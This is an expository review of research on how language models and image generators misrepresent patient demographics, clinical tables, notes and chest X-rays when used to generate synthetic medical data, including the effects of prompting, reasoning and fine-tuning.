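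Veenhuizen and O'Malley inferred ethnicity from names with a tool based on census data. For GPT-3.5, the estimated share of White British patients was 74.4%, exactly the census figure, but the cohort contained no Asian or Black patients. The census is also a lenient comparison for age, because older people see doctors more often.

Different models have different defaults. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, asked three Chinese models for cases of hypertension, diabetes and hepatitis B. They compared 8,289 usable cases with national surveys in China. The models' hypertension patients had little in common:

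| Share of hypertension patients | National survey | Qwen | Ernie | Baichuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic minority | 10.3% | 20.2% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Low education | 79.5% | 17.8% | 90.9% | 33.3% |
| Low income | 78.5% | 43.9% | 94.8% | 73.6% |

A hospital that has measured one model's prior therefore can't assume that another model shares it, even if both come from the same country and generate text in the same language.

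Image generators also have defaults. In *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients*, Wiegand, Jung and colleagues (2025) used Adobe Firefly, Bing Image Generator, Meta Imagine and Midjourney to create 9,060 images of patients with 29 diseases. Two raters judged the sex, age, weight, and race or ethnicity of the patient in each image. White people made up 87% of the patients from Adobe, 78% from Midjourney, 68% from Bing and 28% from Meta, compared with 20% in pooled data on real patients with these diseases. At least 88% of the patients from each generator had a normal weight, compared with 63% of the general population. The weight result is less certain because the raters could often see only the patient's face.

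### Erased differences

The same images also contain the opposite error, in which the link between sex and disease partly disappears. Adobe, Meta and to some extent Midjourney showed both men and women with diseases such as prostate cancer and eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. Yet across all 29 diseases, men made up 42% to 55% of each generator's patients, close to the real 52%.

Wiegand and colleagues suspect that developers caused this by adjusting their generators to show more varied people, though they could not inspect the systems. Zack and colleagues produced a similar effect by telling GPT-4 to avoid bias. It then generated too many women and Black patients across all diseases, regardless of who gets them.

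*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) reversed the usual design and found erased differences between groups in text. The prompts specified each person's race, gender identity, income and relationship status, and the model supplied the symptoms. Keough tested 120 combinations of these traits, each described in two ways, with 30 runs per description on each of GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7. This gave 28,800 completed PHQ-8s, a depression questionnaire with eight questions and a score from 0 to 24. Keough compared the results with NHANES, a large US health survey, using only the simulated patients who were not transgender because the survey does not identify transgender people.

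In the survey, Black adults scored 0.33 points higher than White adults on average, and Hispanic adults 0.24 points higher. In the simulated data, both gaps were slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. These are small differences on a 24-point scale, but a researcher who used the simulated data to study racial disparities in depression would miss them. The models also exaggerated the gap between people with low and high incomes, which was 2.0 points in the survey and 4.75 in the simulated data.

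The simulated people were also too ill. Every group scored 2.8 to 5.5 points too high, and 18.2% of the simulated people reached a score of 10, a common threshold for treatment, compared with 7.5% of real adults. Yet none of the 14,400 simulated people in the comparison scored 20 or more, whereas 0.6% of real adults do. A screening tool trained on these data would therefore be trained on too many mild and moderate cases and no severe ones.

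The excess may partly come from the choice of comparison. Keough's survey data are from 2005 to 2018, and depression has become more common since. Compared with data from 2021 to 2023, the errors were 0.9 to 1.3 points smaller, but none disappeared. The prompts also suggested a medical screening, where people tend to score higher than in a household survey. Compared with ordinary primary care patients, about half of the excess remained.

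Reading individual cases would not have revealed any of this. A depression diagnosis requires at least one of two core symptoms, and 97% of the simulated people with elevated scores had one or both.

### Why reasoning did not remove the errors

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps could in principle include checking the real figures. To test this, Docking, Li and colleagues repeated Zack and colleagues' experiment with OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026). They again used 18 conditions and ten prompts run 100 times each, for a total of 36,000 cases across the two models. They also told the models that the patients were from the United States.

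The reasoning models were no better than GPT-4, and on race they were worse. For each condition, Docking and colleagues subtracted the real share of each group from the generated share:

| Measure | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median excess of Black patients, in percentage points | 15 | 44 | 31 |
| Conditions with an error above 20 points for at least one race | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
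| Conditions with an error above 20 points for sex | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

The GPT-4 figures come from the earlier study, so the prompts were not identical. The added mention of the United States probably matters little, since Zack and colleagues found that it hardly changed GPT-4's output.

Docking and colleagues also read the reasoning behind 20 of DeepSeek-R1's cases. The model used phrases such as "more prevalent in" but no percentages. This leads to the wrong patient because a group at higher risk need not make up most of the patients. Black Americans are about 13% of the US population, so if a disease is three times as common among them as among everyone else, 69% of the patients will still not be Black. A model that makes the patient Black because the disease is more common in Black people ignores the size of the groups. Twenty cases from one model are limited evidence,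 but this mistake would explain why longer deliberation made the error larger.

Having the exact percentages would not be enough either. Each request produces one patient, so the model would still have to choose at random, and reasoning did not make models better at this in the digit experiments by Gu and colleagues.

Keough's results are consistent with this. GLM-4.7 was the only one of the four models that reasoned before answering, and its gap between Black and White people was the furthest from the survey's. It differs from the other three in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

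### Prompts that mention the real figures

Almost none of these prompts gave the model a target distribution, so the studies show what the prior contains, but not that it would override evidence in the prompt. Some came closer to testing this. Zack and colleagues asked GPT-4 to consider how common the disease is in each group, without giving numbers, and the output barely changed. Keough told the models to answer according to statistical likelihood and named federal data sources, but gave no figures from them.

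Xing and Gouliev (2026), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, instructed five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to assign race according to the epidemiological distributions that the study later used as the benchmark. Each model generated 100 cases for each of ten diseases, and all five models' racial distributions differed significantly from the benchmark for every disease. The chi-square statistic, which measures the mismatch, averaged 152 for GPT-4.1, the best model, and 211 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the worst. It would average about 4 for patients drawn at random from the benchmark.

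Undoing the correction for multiple testing makes the published p-values for sarcoidosis identical across all five models. The most likely explanation is that every model made all 100 patients Black, despite the instruction.

This is the best evidence so far that the prior can persist despite an instruction, but Xing and Gouliev did not run the same prompts without the instruction, so the instruction may have helped somewhat. Their description also doesn't make clear whether the prompt listed the percentages or only referred to them. Because each call produced one patient, the models again had to choose at random.

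In other cases, information in the prompt moved the output too far. For *Through a Glass Darkly*, Andrew and Montalbano (2025) had GPT-3.5 write exam cases for five inherited conditions. All 20 sickle cell patients were African American. They then asked the model how common the disease is in other populations and had it write new cases with its answer still in the conversation. African American patients fell to 25% of the sickle cell cases. For beta-thalassemia, a blood disorder associated with the Mediterranean region, Mediterranean patients fell from 100% to 0%. The overshoot is not surprising, because the follow-up question pointed away from the usual group, but it shows that a few sentences can displace this part of the prior.

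The images matched the target population more closely when code made the random choice instead of the model. *Ensuring Appropriate Representation in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Medical Imagery* (O'Malley, Veenhuizen and Ahmed, 2024) compared skin tones in generated images of psoriasis with those of the US population, on a scale from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). With DALL-E 3 on its own, 1% of the images had a tone of 6 or darker, compared with 21% of the population. The study then used a prompt that had ChatGPT run code to draw a random number, look up the matching skin tone in a table of US figures, and pass it to DALL-E 3. This raised the share to 11% and reduced the total variation distance across the whole scale from 0.40 to 0.19. With 100 images, chance alone would give a distance of about 0.11.

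The remaining shortage of dark skin could mean that the image generator lightened some of the tones it received, or that ChatGPT did not always follow the procedure. O'Malley and colleagues did not check which.

The same approach works for details other than demographics. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o gave almost every patient a penicillin allergy. The pipeline now draws each patient's allergy at random according to national prevalence and puts the result in the prompt.

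The newest models in these experiments are Keough's Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7, in versions from December 2025. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, a review of 72 studies of model-written teaching cases, found only two that used a GPT-5 model and only eight that assessed bias in any way. Newer models may have smaller errors, as GPT-4o did on heart disease, or larger ones, as o3-mini did on race.

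## How close are model-written records and notes to those of a real hospital?

Most experiments in the previous section counted the race, sex or age of invented patients. A hospital also needs the other columns of synthetic tables, and the text of synthetic notes, to resemble its own data. Tables are easier to check than notes, because researchers can compare each column with the real one.

### A table from descriptions alone

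Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, had GPT-4o imitate VitalDB, an open database of patients who had non-cardiac surgery at a hospital in Seoul. They used 13 columns and 6,166 patients, and put no real records in the prompt. One prompt described the columns only in words, and the other added the mean, range and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of most numerical columns, and the percentage of patients in each category of the other columns.

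| Column | Real patients | Words only | With statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age, years | 57.7 | 53.5 | 58.0 |
| Mean height, cm | 162.5 | 174.5 | 162.4 |
| Mean weight, kg | 61.8 | 97.4 | 61.7 |
| Mean body mass index (BMI) | 23.3 | 32.6 | 23.6 |
| Mean length of operation, hours | 2.3 | 6.5 | 2.3 |
| Diabetes | 10.4% | 49.9% | 10.5% |
| Transfusion during surgery | 5.3% | 50.2% | 5.1% |

When GPT-4o was prompted with words only, two of the 13 columns matched the real data. These were sex and the patient number, which counts from 1 to 6,166. GPT-4o put 19% of its patients in the class for people not expected to survive without the operation, but none of the real patients were in that class.

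These numbers look like the output of a random number generator. The ages run from 18 to 89 and average 53.5, the middle of that range. Height, weight and length of operation also average the middle of their ranges, and yes-or-no columns are split almost evenly. The highest BMI, 66.2, comes from combining the shortest height, 150 cm, with the greatest weight, 149 kg. GPT-4o probably wrote a short program that drew every value with equal probability, since Barr, Quan and colleagues used the chat version, which can run code. If so, the model's pre-trained knowledge supplied little more than the ranges. By contrast, GPT-4 produced typical patients when it wrote each case itself.

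### What the supplied statistics explain

When the prompt included statistics, 12 of the 13 columns no longer differed significantly from the real ones. But the tests compared means and percentages, which the prompt already contained. A short script that samples each column separately from those statistics would pass the same tests. The result shows that GPT-4o can follow a numerical specification, but tells us little about what it knows of surgical patients.

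The only column that failed was BMI, which GPT-4o calculated correctly from each patient's height and weight. The average height and weight were both right, but the average BMI was too high. Barr, Quan and colleagues did not check correlations, but their published figures allow a rough test. If height and weight were unrelated, the average BMI would be about 23.6, which is the value in the artificial table. The standard deviation of BMI also works out at about 5.2 in the artificial data and 3.6 in the real data. In real patients, taller people tend to weigh more, which keeps BMI within a narrower range. So the table probably passed 12 of 13 tests without reproducing the link between height and weight.

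Barr, Guo and Sezgin (2025) did include a relation in their prompt. *Zero-Shot Generation of Synthetic Neurosurgical Data with Large Language Models* used the records of 139 patients aged 65 or over who had neurosurgery in Milan. The prompt listed the statistics of all 12 original columns, including the percentages of 20 tissue diagnoses. It also specified a correlation of 0.57 between the severity of complications and a loss of independence by discharge, the only pair of columns with a correlation above 0.5. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The researchers ran the prompt ten times and compared the results with those of CTGAN, the generative adversarial network from the lock-in experiments, which they trained on the real records.

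GPT-4o reproduced the distribution of diagnoses closely. Its tables had a TVD of 0.10 to 0.11 from the real column, compared with 0.39 for CTGAN's. Drawing 139 patients at random from the correct percentages would give an expected TVD of about 0.11, so GPT-4o did about as well as random sampling would. CTGAN had a harder task, because it had to learn the percentages from 139 records while GPT-4o received them in the prompt. In the 494-value job column, by contrast, models that received no category frequencies had a TVD above 0.8.

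The correlation was much less reliable. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.77 over the ten runs, whereas most samples of this size would fall between about 0.45 and 0.67 by chance alone. When Barr, Guo and Sezgin asked for 1,390 patients instead, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.46 and CTGAN's was 0.55. The 12 columns form 66 pairs, and the study did not test whether the relationships missing from the prompt were correct, except those among BMI, height and weight. GPT-4o had to make up heights and weights to fit each patient's BMI, and the arithmetic was again correct.

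The team also trained a classifier on the 1,390 artificial patients to predict which real patients would lose independence. This classifier and one trained on CTGAN's data both had an F1 score of 0.71. F1 combines the share of flagged patients who have the outcome with the share of patients with the outcome who are flagged. The published scores imply that the classifier flagged 62 of the 139 real patients, including 36 of the 40 who had lost independence. About as many patients, 63, had a complication of some kind, so the classifier may have learned little beyond the relation stated in the prompt. The F1 scores are also optimistic for both methods, because the team chose the cutoff for flagging patients using the same real patients it tested on.

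### What happens with more columns

A prompt can state one correlation, but the number of possible relations between columns grows much faster than the number of columns. Lin, Yu and Lee (2025), in *A Case Study Exploring the Current Landscape of Synthetic Medical Record Generation*, tested how this affects the generated data. Their version of eICU, a database of intensive care stays at many US hospitals, had 88,857 stays and 83 columns. They gave OpenAI's o1 prompts that included a sample of real rows, and it generated 1,000 artificial patients. They then trained a model on these patients to predict death in intensive care and tested it on real eICU patients.

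With all 83 columns, Lin and colleagues tried four ways of writing the prompt and got AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.62. The two prompts whose individual columns were closer to the real ones gave 0.48 and 0.51, while the other two gave 0.54 and 0.62. Matching the marginal distributions more closely therefore did not make the data more useful for prediction.

Next they generated only the columns that mattered most for predicting death:

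| Columns | Pairs of columns | AUROC on real patients |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.81 |
| 15 | 105 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.53 |

The 20 columns include the ten that worked well, so the larger table should have contained at least as much information about who dies. Lin and colleagues think the model could not handle the growing number of dependencies between columns. o1 may instead have drawn more of the columns independently as the table grew, but they did not examine how it produced the rows. They also do not report repeating the generation, so chance may account for part of the drop. Gemini and Claude models also peaked at ten columns. With ten columns, generating 10,000 patients instead of 1,000 raised o1's AUROC to 0.92, so a table with few columns can be quite useful.

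Among the important columns in the 83-column table, bilirubin, creatinine and a blood-clotting test matched the real data worst. Bilirubin and creatinine are near normal in many patients and very high in those whose liver or kidneys are failing, so a generator that doesn't reproduce the very high values leaves out the sickest patients. Skew alone can't explain the poor match, because length of hospital stay is usually skewed too and matched almost perfectly.

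Lin and colleagues conclude that such data would not carry over well between hospitals. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, because they pooled patients from all the eICU hospitals and took the example rows from the same database. The Seoul and Milan studies each used a single hospital. So none of the three studies shows whether a table made to resemble one hospital would work at another.

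### Measuring the gap in text

Notes have no columns to compare, so researchers first convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in which texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *Knowledge-Infused Prompting* (2023) compared the embeddings of real and model-written medical text with a measure called central moment discrepancy (CMD). If X is the set of real embeddings and Y the set of synthetic ones,

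CMD(X, Y) = ‖mean(X) − mean(Y)‖ / R + Σ ‖cₖ(X) − cₖ(Y)‖ / Rᵏ

where the sum runs from k = 2 to 5. R is the width of the range that the numbers can take. The term c₂ describes how widely the numbers spread around their mean, c₃ how lopsided the spread is, and c₄ and c₅ capture finer features of its shape. Suppose that half of a clinic's letters are short and urgent and half are long and calm, while a model writes only medium-length, neutral ones. The averages might agree, but the spread would not, and the CMD would be above 0. The measure treats each number in the embedding separately, so like a comparison of marginal distributions it can miss relations between them.

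The team compared text from a 2023 version of ChatGPT with six datasets. The CMD was high when the prompt contained only a task description, and it stayed high with five real examples for each label. The generated texts also mentioned fewer different clinical entities, such as diseases and drugs, and repeated a few of them often. Real patient questions included urgent and informal ones, while the generated questions mostly followed one template.

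The proposed remedy, ClinGen, makes each prompt different. A program picks a topic at random, either from a knowledge graph (a database of medical concepts and the links between them) or from a list that ChatGPT wrote beforehand. It adds a writing style at random, such as "medical literature" or "patient-doctor dialogues", and then the few real examples. ClinGen lowered the CMD on all six datasets. To check variety, the team measured the average similarity between pairs of texts, where lower means more varied:

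| Type of text | Real | No examples | Five examples per label | ClinGen, graph | ClinGen, ChatGPT's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer research | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Drugs that cause disease | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Patients' health questions | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Disease names | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

In the last row, ClinGen's texts are more varied than the real ones and the plain examples come closer to them, so more variety does not always make synthetic text more realistic. A graph lists both rare and common diseases, so drawing from it at random improves coverage but does not reflect how often a hospital sees each disease.

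ClinGen also made the data more useful for training. On four datasets where a model must find the names of diseases or chemicals, models trained on data made with ClinGen's graph reached an F1 of 64 out of 100, compared with 60 for the best earlier method and 90 for the full real training data. However, most of the study's 18 datasets consist of sentences from research articles or similar public text, so the results are weak evidence about hospital notes.

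### Mental health records without real examples

In *Almost Clinical*, Sharoff, Baker and colleagues (2026) generated whole documents like those British mental health services write. They combined eight characteristics, such as age, diagnosis and medication, into 12,960 patient stories. Two small open models, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion, turned every story into an initial assessment, a letter to or from a family doctor, a referral and a care plan. Baker, a professor of mental health nursing, reviewed a sample of 192 documents.

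The model-written documents mostly had a suitable structure, correct terms and believable combinations of symptoms, diagnoses and treatments, but the details were often wrong for the setting. Referral letters explained what an SSRI (a common type of antidepressant) is, which their professional readers already know. Some care plans opened like expert reports to a court. Sharoff and colleagues suspect that the models learned this style from textbooks, research papers and legal documents, because real patient records are unlikely to be in their training text.

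Baker also found vague entries, such as "antipsychotics" where a real record would name the drug. Doses varied without reason and were often at or above the top of the recommended range. The models sometimes recommended valproate, which can harm an unborn child, to women of childbearing age. Llama confused two sections of the law under which British hospitals detain patients. It also mentioned marijuana about 24 times as often per story for Afro-Caribbean patients as for White British ones.

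Sharoff and colleagues also see an American influence, because Mistral wrote "psychotherapy" more often than "CBT", the talking therapy that British services usually offer first. This is weaker evidence, since CBT is a form of psychotherapy. The study has no real records for comparison and relies on one reviewer. Larger models might avoid the errors about drugs and the law.

### Which parts of the pattern hold up?

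These studies suggest that model-written records and notes keep typical terms and a plausible structure but tend to lose local abbreviations, contradictions, rare findings and the spread of values. This is expected because medical terms and the layout of a discharge letter are common in public text, but one hospital's shorthand is not. A model that favors likely wording will also tend to leave out unusual details. The evidence is much stronger for some parts of this pattern than for others.

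The best evidence that model-written notes resemble real ones in terms and structure comes from *Linguistic Fidelity and Classification Performance of Large Language Models* (Cox, Lin and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4o wrote operation notes for three types of cleft surgery, with real notes from one US hospital as examples in the prompt. The generated notes scored 0.86 to 0.88 for similarity in meaning to the real ones, where 1 is the highest score. The patterns of nouns, verbs and other word types were also close, but the wording overlapped much less. It is hard to say how good 0.86 is, because Cox and colleagues did not report how similar the real notes were to one another. The surgeon who read 30 of the generated notes found them acceptable, although some steps of the operation were slightly out of order.

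**Abbreviations and local style.** The pipeline that randomized penicillin allergies now adds abbreviations in a separate step. After feedback from clinicians, *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* also added typing errors using a program that swaps or drops letters, with an error rate set for each fictional staff member. These additions suggest that the model's own text was too tidy.

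A model can write untidy notes if the prompt calls for them. Songsiritat (2025), an Australian family doctor, used GPT-5 to generate the 500 notes in *SynGP500*, with instructions that covered the setting, the patient's circumstances and the habits of an imaginary doctor. One note, on a skin infection, is full of arrows and shorthand such as "C/O" for the patient's complaint. About 0.8% of the words in the collection are misspelled. Songsiritat had no access to real Australian notes, so we don't know whether the shorthand resembles that used in a real practice.

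Models can also pick up a local style from real examples. In Cox and colleagues' study, the generated notes imitated the surgeon whose notes were in the prompt, including the amount of anatomical detail. This is a mixed success, because other surgeons at the same hospital may write more briefly. *Measuring the gap* reports that studies disagree on whether model-written notes match a particular institution's style. Differences between prompts may explain some of the disagreement.

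**Contradictions.** This is the least tested part of the claim. Real records often contain contradictions, such as two medication lists that differ, but none of these studies counted them in real and generated notes. Songsiritat's notes include patients who stop taking their tablets or argue with the doctor about a scan, but a doctor's note of such a disagreement is not a contradiction in the record.

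**Rare findings and detail.** The most demanding test gives the model the whole real note, so missing information can't explain its errors. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had three open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters rewrite 4.6 million notes from the MIMIC databases. Predictions that depend on a patient's overall condition, such as death in hospital, worked about as well with the rewritten notes as with the originals. When the task was to assign diagnosis codes from a set of about 8,000, F1 fell by 4% to 10%.

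A small sample of notes was also broken into single facts and checked with Gemini 2.5. When rewriting notes of more than 2,000 words, Llama kept only 31% of the original facts, compared with 72% for Mistral. Most of the facts in the rewritten notes were correct, at 90% for Llama and 96% for Mistral. Rewriting in pieces of about 150 words raised the share of facts Llama kept to 79%, but the share that were correct fell to 87%, because a model that sees only part of a note has to guess the context. The models also misread shorthand, such as reading a blood pressure as a breathing rate. A lack of hospital data is therefore not the only cause of the loss, although larger models may keep more facts.

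When the prompt listed the percentage of each tissue diagnosis, GPT-4o generated tables with rare diagnoses at about the right rate. Five of the 20 diagnoses were missing from the best of its ten tables, but each had only one or two real cases, so a random sample of 139 patients would often miss them too. For the SynGP500 notes, Songsiritat chose the conditions from a training curriculum and national consultation figures, and most of the listed reasons for a visit were within one or two percentage points of their share in real practice. Reasons grouped as "other" made up 28% of the notes and 40% of real consultations. Songsiritat intended this difference, but it means the notes leave out some of the variety of everyday practice.

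*Leveraging reddit data for context-enhanced synthetic health data generation* compared how varied generated and real notes are. On a scale where higher means more varied, generated notes meant to help detect low self-esteem scored 0.46, and real notes from the Mayo Clinic scored 0.70. The generated notes also used a smaller vocabulary relative to their length, though that ratio depends on how much text each collection contains. Songsiritat says that simple prompting yields templated, repetitive notes, but the study did not generate any notes that way for comparison.

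SynGP500's notes have a mean similarity of 0.52, or a variety of 0.48 on the same scale. This is close to the variety of the generated notes about self-esteem and well below that of the real notes, even though SynGP500 covers far more conditions. The comparison is loose, because the studies may have used different embedding models and their notes come from different kinds of care. Songsiritat presents the similarity figure as evidence that the notes are diverse, but we can't tell how much variety they should have without real family-practice notes to compare them with.

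## What does fine-tuning fix, and which clinical features still go missing?

In the lock-in experiments, LoRA fine-tuning moved most of the table towards the target and cut Qwen's error in the 494-value job column from 0.83 to 0.155, but it brought back at most 26% of the rare but important fraud cases. The same pattern appears in medical images, where the cause is easier to look for because researchers can train an image generator's parts one at a time.

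### How a latent diffusion model makes an image

Most of this research adapts Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model with public weights that learned from billions of captioned pictures from the web. It is a latent diffusion model, which means that it works on a compressed version of the image, and it has three main parts:

- The variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the image. Its encoder turns a color image of 512 × 512 pixels into a grid of 64 × 64 cells with four numbers in each, which is 48 times less data. Its decoder turns such a grid back into an image.
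- The text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use one called CLIP.
- The U-Net is a neural network that removes noise from the compressed grid, guided by the encoded prompt.

Each training step takes one image with its caption, compresses the image into a grid z, and mixes it with a grid of random noise ε:

z_t = √a_t · z + √(1 − a_t) · ε

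The number a_t depends on a randomly chosen step t. It runs from almost 1, where the image is nearly intact, to almost 0, where only noise is left. The U-Net receives z_t, t and the encoded caption, and predicts the noise. The loss, which training reduces, is the average squared difference between the predicted noise ε̂ and the true noise over the whole grid:

loss = average of (ε − ε̂)²

To generate an image, a program starts from pure noise, uses the U-Net to predict the noise, removes a little of it and repeats this up to about a hundred times. The decoder then turns the result into a picture. At each step, most programs make one prediction with the prompt and one without, and exaggerate the difference between them. Exaggerating it more makes the image follow the prompt more closely but reduces variety.

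Small details may go missing because the loss is averaged over all 4,096 cells. A lung nodule 24 pixels across covers only about 3 × 3 cells, so leaving it out hardly changes the average, while drawing the ribs or the heart wrongly changes it much more. Several of the results below fit this explanation, although none of the studies isolates the effect.

### Where the general image knowledge sits

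In *Medical diffusion on a budget*, de Wilde, Saha and colleagues (2024) prompted an untuned Stable Diffusion model for prostate MRI scans and got highly unrealistic images. Chest X-rays, which are probably much more common on the web, were better but lacked the medical content. In *Adapting Pretrained Vision-Language Foundational Models to Medical Imaging Domains*, Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues (2022) requested X-rays with and without a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). A classifier trained on real X-rays could not distinguish the two groups (AUROC 0.51).

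Chambon and colleagues then checked each part of the model separately. To test the VAE, they used it to compress and restore 1,000 real chest X-rays from each of two hospitals. A radiologist rated 100 of the restored images 4.5 out of 5 on average. Lettering became unreadable and some wires blurred, but the medical content mostly survived. The classifier found effusions as well in the restored images as in the originals, while its AUROC for lung lesions fell from 0.77 to 0.73. The sample had only about 77 images with lesions, so part of that drop may be chance. Still, the VAE can weaken a small finding before the U-Net is involved.

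Other researchers disagree about whether the VAE needs medical training. *UniMedVL* (2025) reports that a general-purpose VAE reconstructed eight types of medical image well without medical training. *MedVAE* (2025) added a second training stage because doctors rely on subtle details that ordinary training can lose. In *DM4CT* (2026), an untuned VAE kept the fine detail of CT scans when it compressed and reconstructed them, but a diffusion model built on it failed to generate scans properly from other inputs.

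CLIP's text encoder also did better than expected. Chambon and colleagues took 700 summaries from radiology reports and found the ten others that the encoder placed closest to each one. On average, 53% of these neighbors had the same diagnostic label, which was better than four of six encoders trained on medical text. The best of the six reached 61%. CLIP's results ranged from 81% for "No Finding", the label for a normal X-ray, to 26% for "lung opacity". The medical encoders also did poorly on lung opacity, probably because the term covers any abnormally white area, whatever the cause.

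The remaining component was the U-Net, which holds most of what the model learned about how things look and which words go with which shapes. Chambon and colleagues trained it on five normal X-rays and five with an effusion, and added images generated by the original model to limit forgetting. The classifier could then separate generated normal images from generated effusion images almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98. Without the added images, the AUROC was 0.46. The generated images also lacked variety, which is unsurprising with ten training images.

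Fine-tuning methods differ in how much of the model they can change. Textual inversion adds a made-up word to the vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent it, so the model can only recombine shapes it can already draw. LoRA changes the U-Net through small added matrices. DoRA, a variant of LoRA, trains the direction and size of each change separately. BitFit trains only the constants that each layer adds to its output, while full U-Net tuning can change every weight in the U-Net.

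### RoentGen

A few weeks after the five-image experiment, the same group (Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues, 2022, *RoentGen*) trained the U-Net and text encoder together on up to 175,622 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, using the radiologist's summary of each as the caption. Their main model used 38,009 of these, all taken from the same angle. Users could then specify the side or size of an effusion.

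The team also tested how much the U-Net's pre-training on general images helped by resetting its weights to random values and training it from scratch on the same X-rays. After 1,000 training steps, the reset model's images were clearly less like real X-rays than the pre-trained model's. After 60,000 steps the gap had narrowed, and a classifier recognized five common findings about equally well in both models' images (average AUROC 0.82 for the reset model and 0.81 for the pre-trained one). With tens of thousands of target images, general pre-training mostly made training faster.

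The classifier results for individual findings show where the model fell short. For cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, the AUROC was 0.84 on both real and generated images, and for lung opacity it was 0.68 on real images and 0.66 on generated ones. It dropped from 0.65 to 0.54 for lung lesions and from 0.60 to 0.47, no better than chance, for pneumonia. The argument about the loss would predict the difference between cardiomegaly and lung lesions, because an enlarged heart takes up much of the image and a lesion very little. Pneumonia is harder to explain this way, but the classifier was poor at finding it in real images too.

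Two radiologists compared 104 pairs of real and generated images and could usually tell which was which, because electrodes and other devices almost always looked wrong. They also scored how well 107 images matched their prompts, from −2 (not at all) to 2 (perfectly). A 0 meant that the image showed the most obvious finding but not everything in the prompt. Their average scores were 0.41 and 0.29.

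### Which findings survived in Pixels Under Pressure

RoentGen doesn't show what a hospital would lose by choosing a cheaper method. *Pixels Under Pressure* (TehraniNasab, Kumar and Arbel, 2025) compared eleven ways of adapting Stable Diffusion to X-rays from CheXpert, a public Stanford Hospital dataset. Each caption read "Chest X-ray of a subject with", followed by one or more findings. Five of the methods, including all those that left the U-Net unchanged, produced images too unrealistic to analyze.

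For each of the other six, the team generated 5,000 images per finding and ran them through a classifier already trained on chest X-rays. The table gives the percentage of images that the classifier placed in the class named in the prompt:

| Class in the prompt | U-Net | U-Net + text encoder | U-Net + VAE | LoRA | DoRA | BitFit | *Training images with the label* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
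| No Finding | 91.6 | 96.9 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 98.8 | 86.4 | *1,801* |
| Cardiomegaly | 24.1 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 4.8 | *3,173* |
| Lung opacity | 10.7 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 12.6 | *10,269* |
| Edema | 25.7 | 8.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 9.8 | *6,447* |
| Pneumothorax | 15.7 | 10.0 | 48.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 13.4 | *2,196* |
| Pleural effusion | 21.6 | 5.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 5.0 | *9,001* |

Edema is fluid in the lungs, and a pneumothorax is a collapsed lung. The paper's text contradicts its tables in places, and the tables are more reliable. For example, the text gives edema's 25.7% as the result for lung opacity.

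LoRA's images looked like chest X-rays, and TehraniNasab and colleagues judged that they could show the main signs of disease. But the classifier labeled nearly all of them healthy when the prompt called for a healthy patient, and when the prompt called for a disease, it found that disease in almost none. Full U-Net tuning did better on every disease, but the classifier still found no enlarged heart in about three quarters of the images meant to show one, and no lung opacity in about nine tenths. LoRA trained only 1.59 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the U-Net's total. The saving in time was smaller. An epoch, one pass through the training data, took 61 to 70 seconds with the lighter methods and 77 to 177 seconds with full tuning.

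The Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a set contains, was 5.65 for full U-Net tuning and 2.64 for LoRA. One would expect this gap if the LoRA model produced much the same chest image whatever the prompt.

### Why the diseases may have gone missing

The number of training images can't explain the pattern. "No Finding" had the fewest images (1,801) but the best results with every method, while lung opacity had the most images and some of the worst results.

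One likely reason is that every training image, sick or healthy, shows the model what ribs, lungs and a heart look like, and a healthy chest requires little more than that. Only some of the images show how a particular disease changes this common pattern. On this account, the adapted model now defaults to the typical chest in its training set. This image generator made patients too healthy, unlike the language models in earlier sections, which often made them too ill.

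The captions may have made diseases harder to learn. Many patients have several findings at once, and the test images with any finding show on average about 1.7 of the five diseases in the table. The captions could also name eight other findings. A caption such as "lung opacity, edema, pleural effusion" doesn't indicate which white area belongs to which term. "No Finding" avoids this problem because it normally appears alone. *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* (Vilouras, Stogiannidis and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence of this weakness in a standard text-conditioned model, which had not learned to connect the findings in a report with the matching areas of the X-ray.

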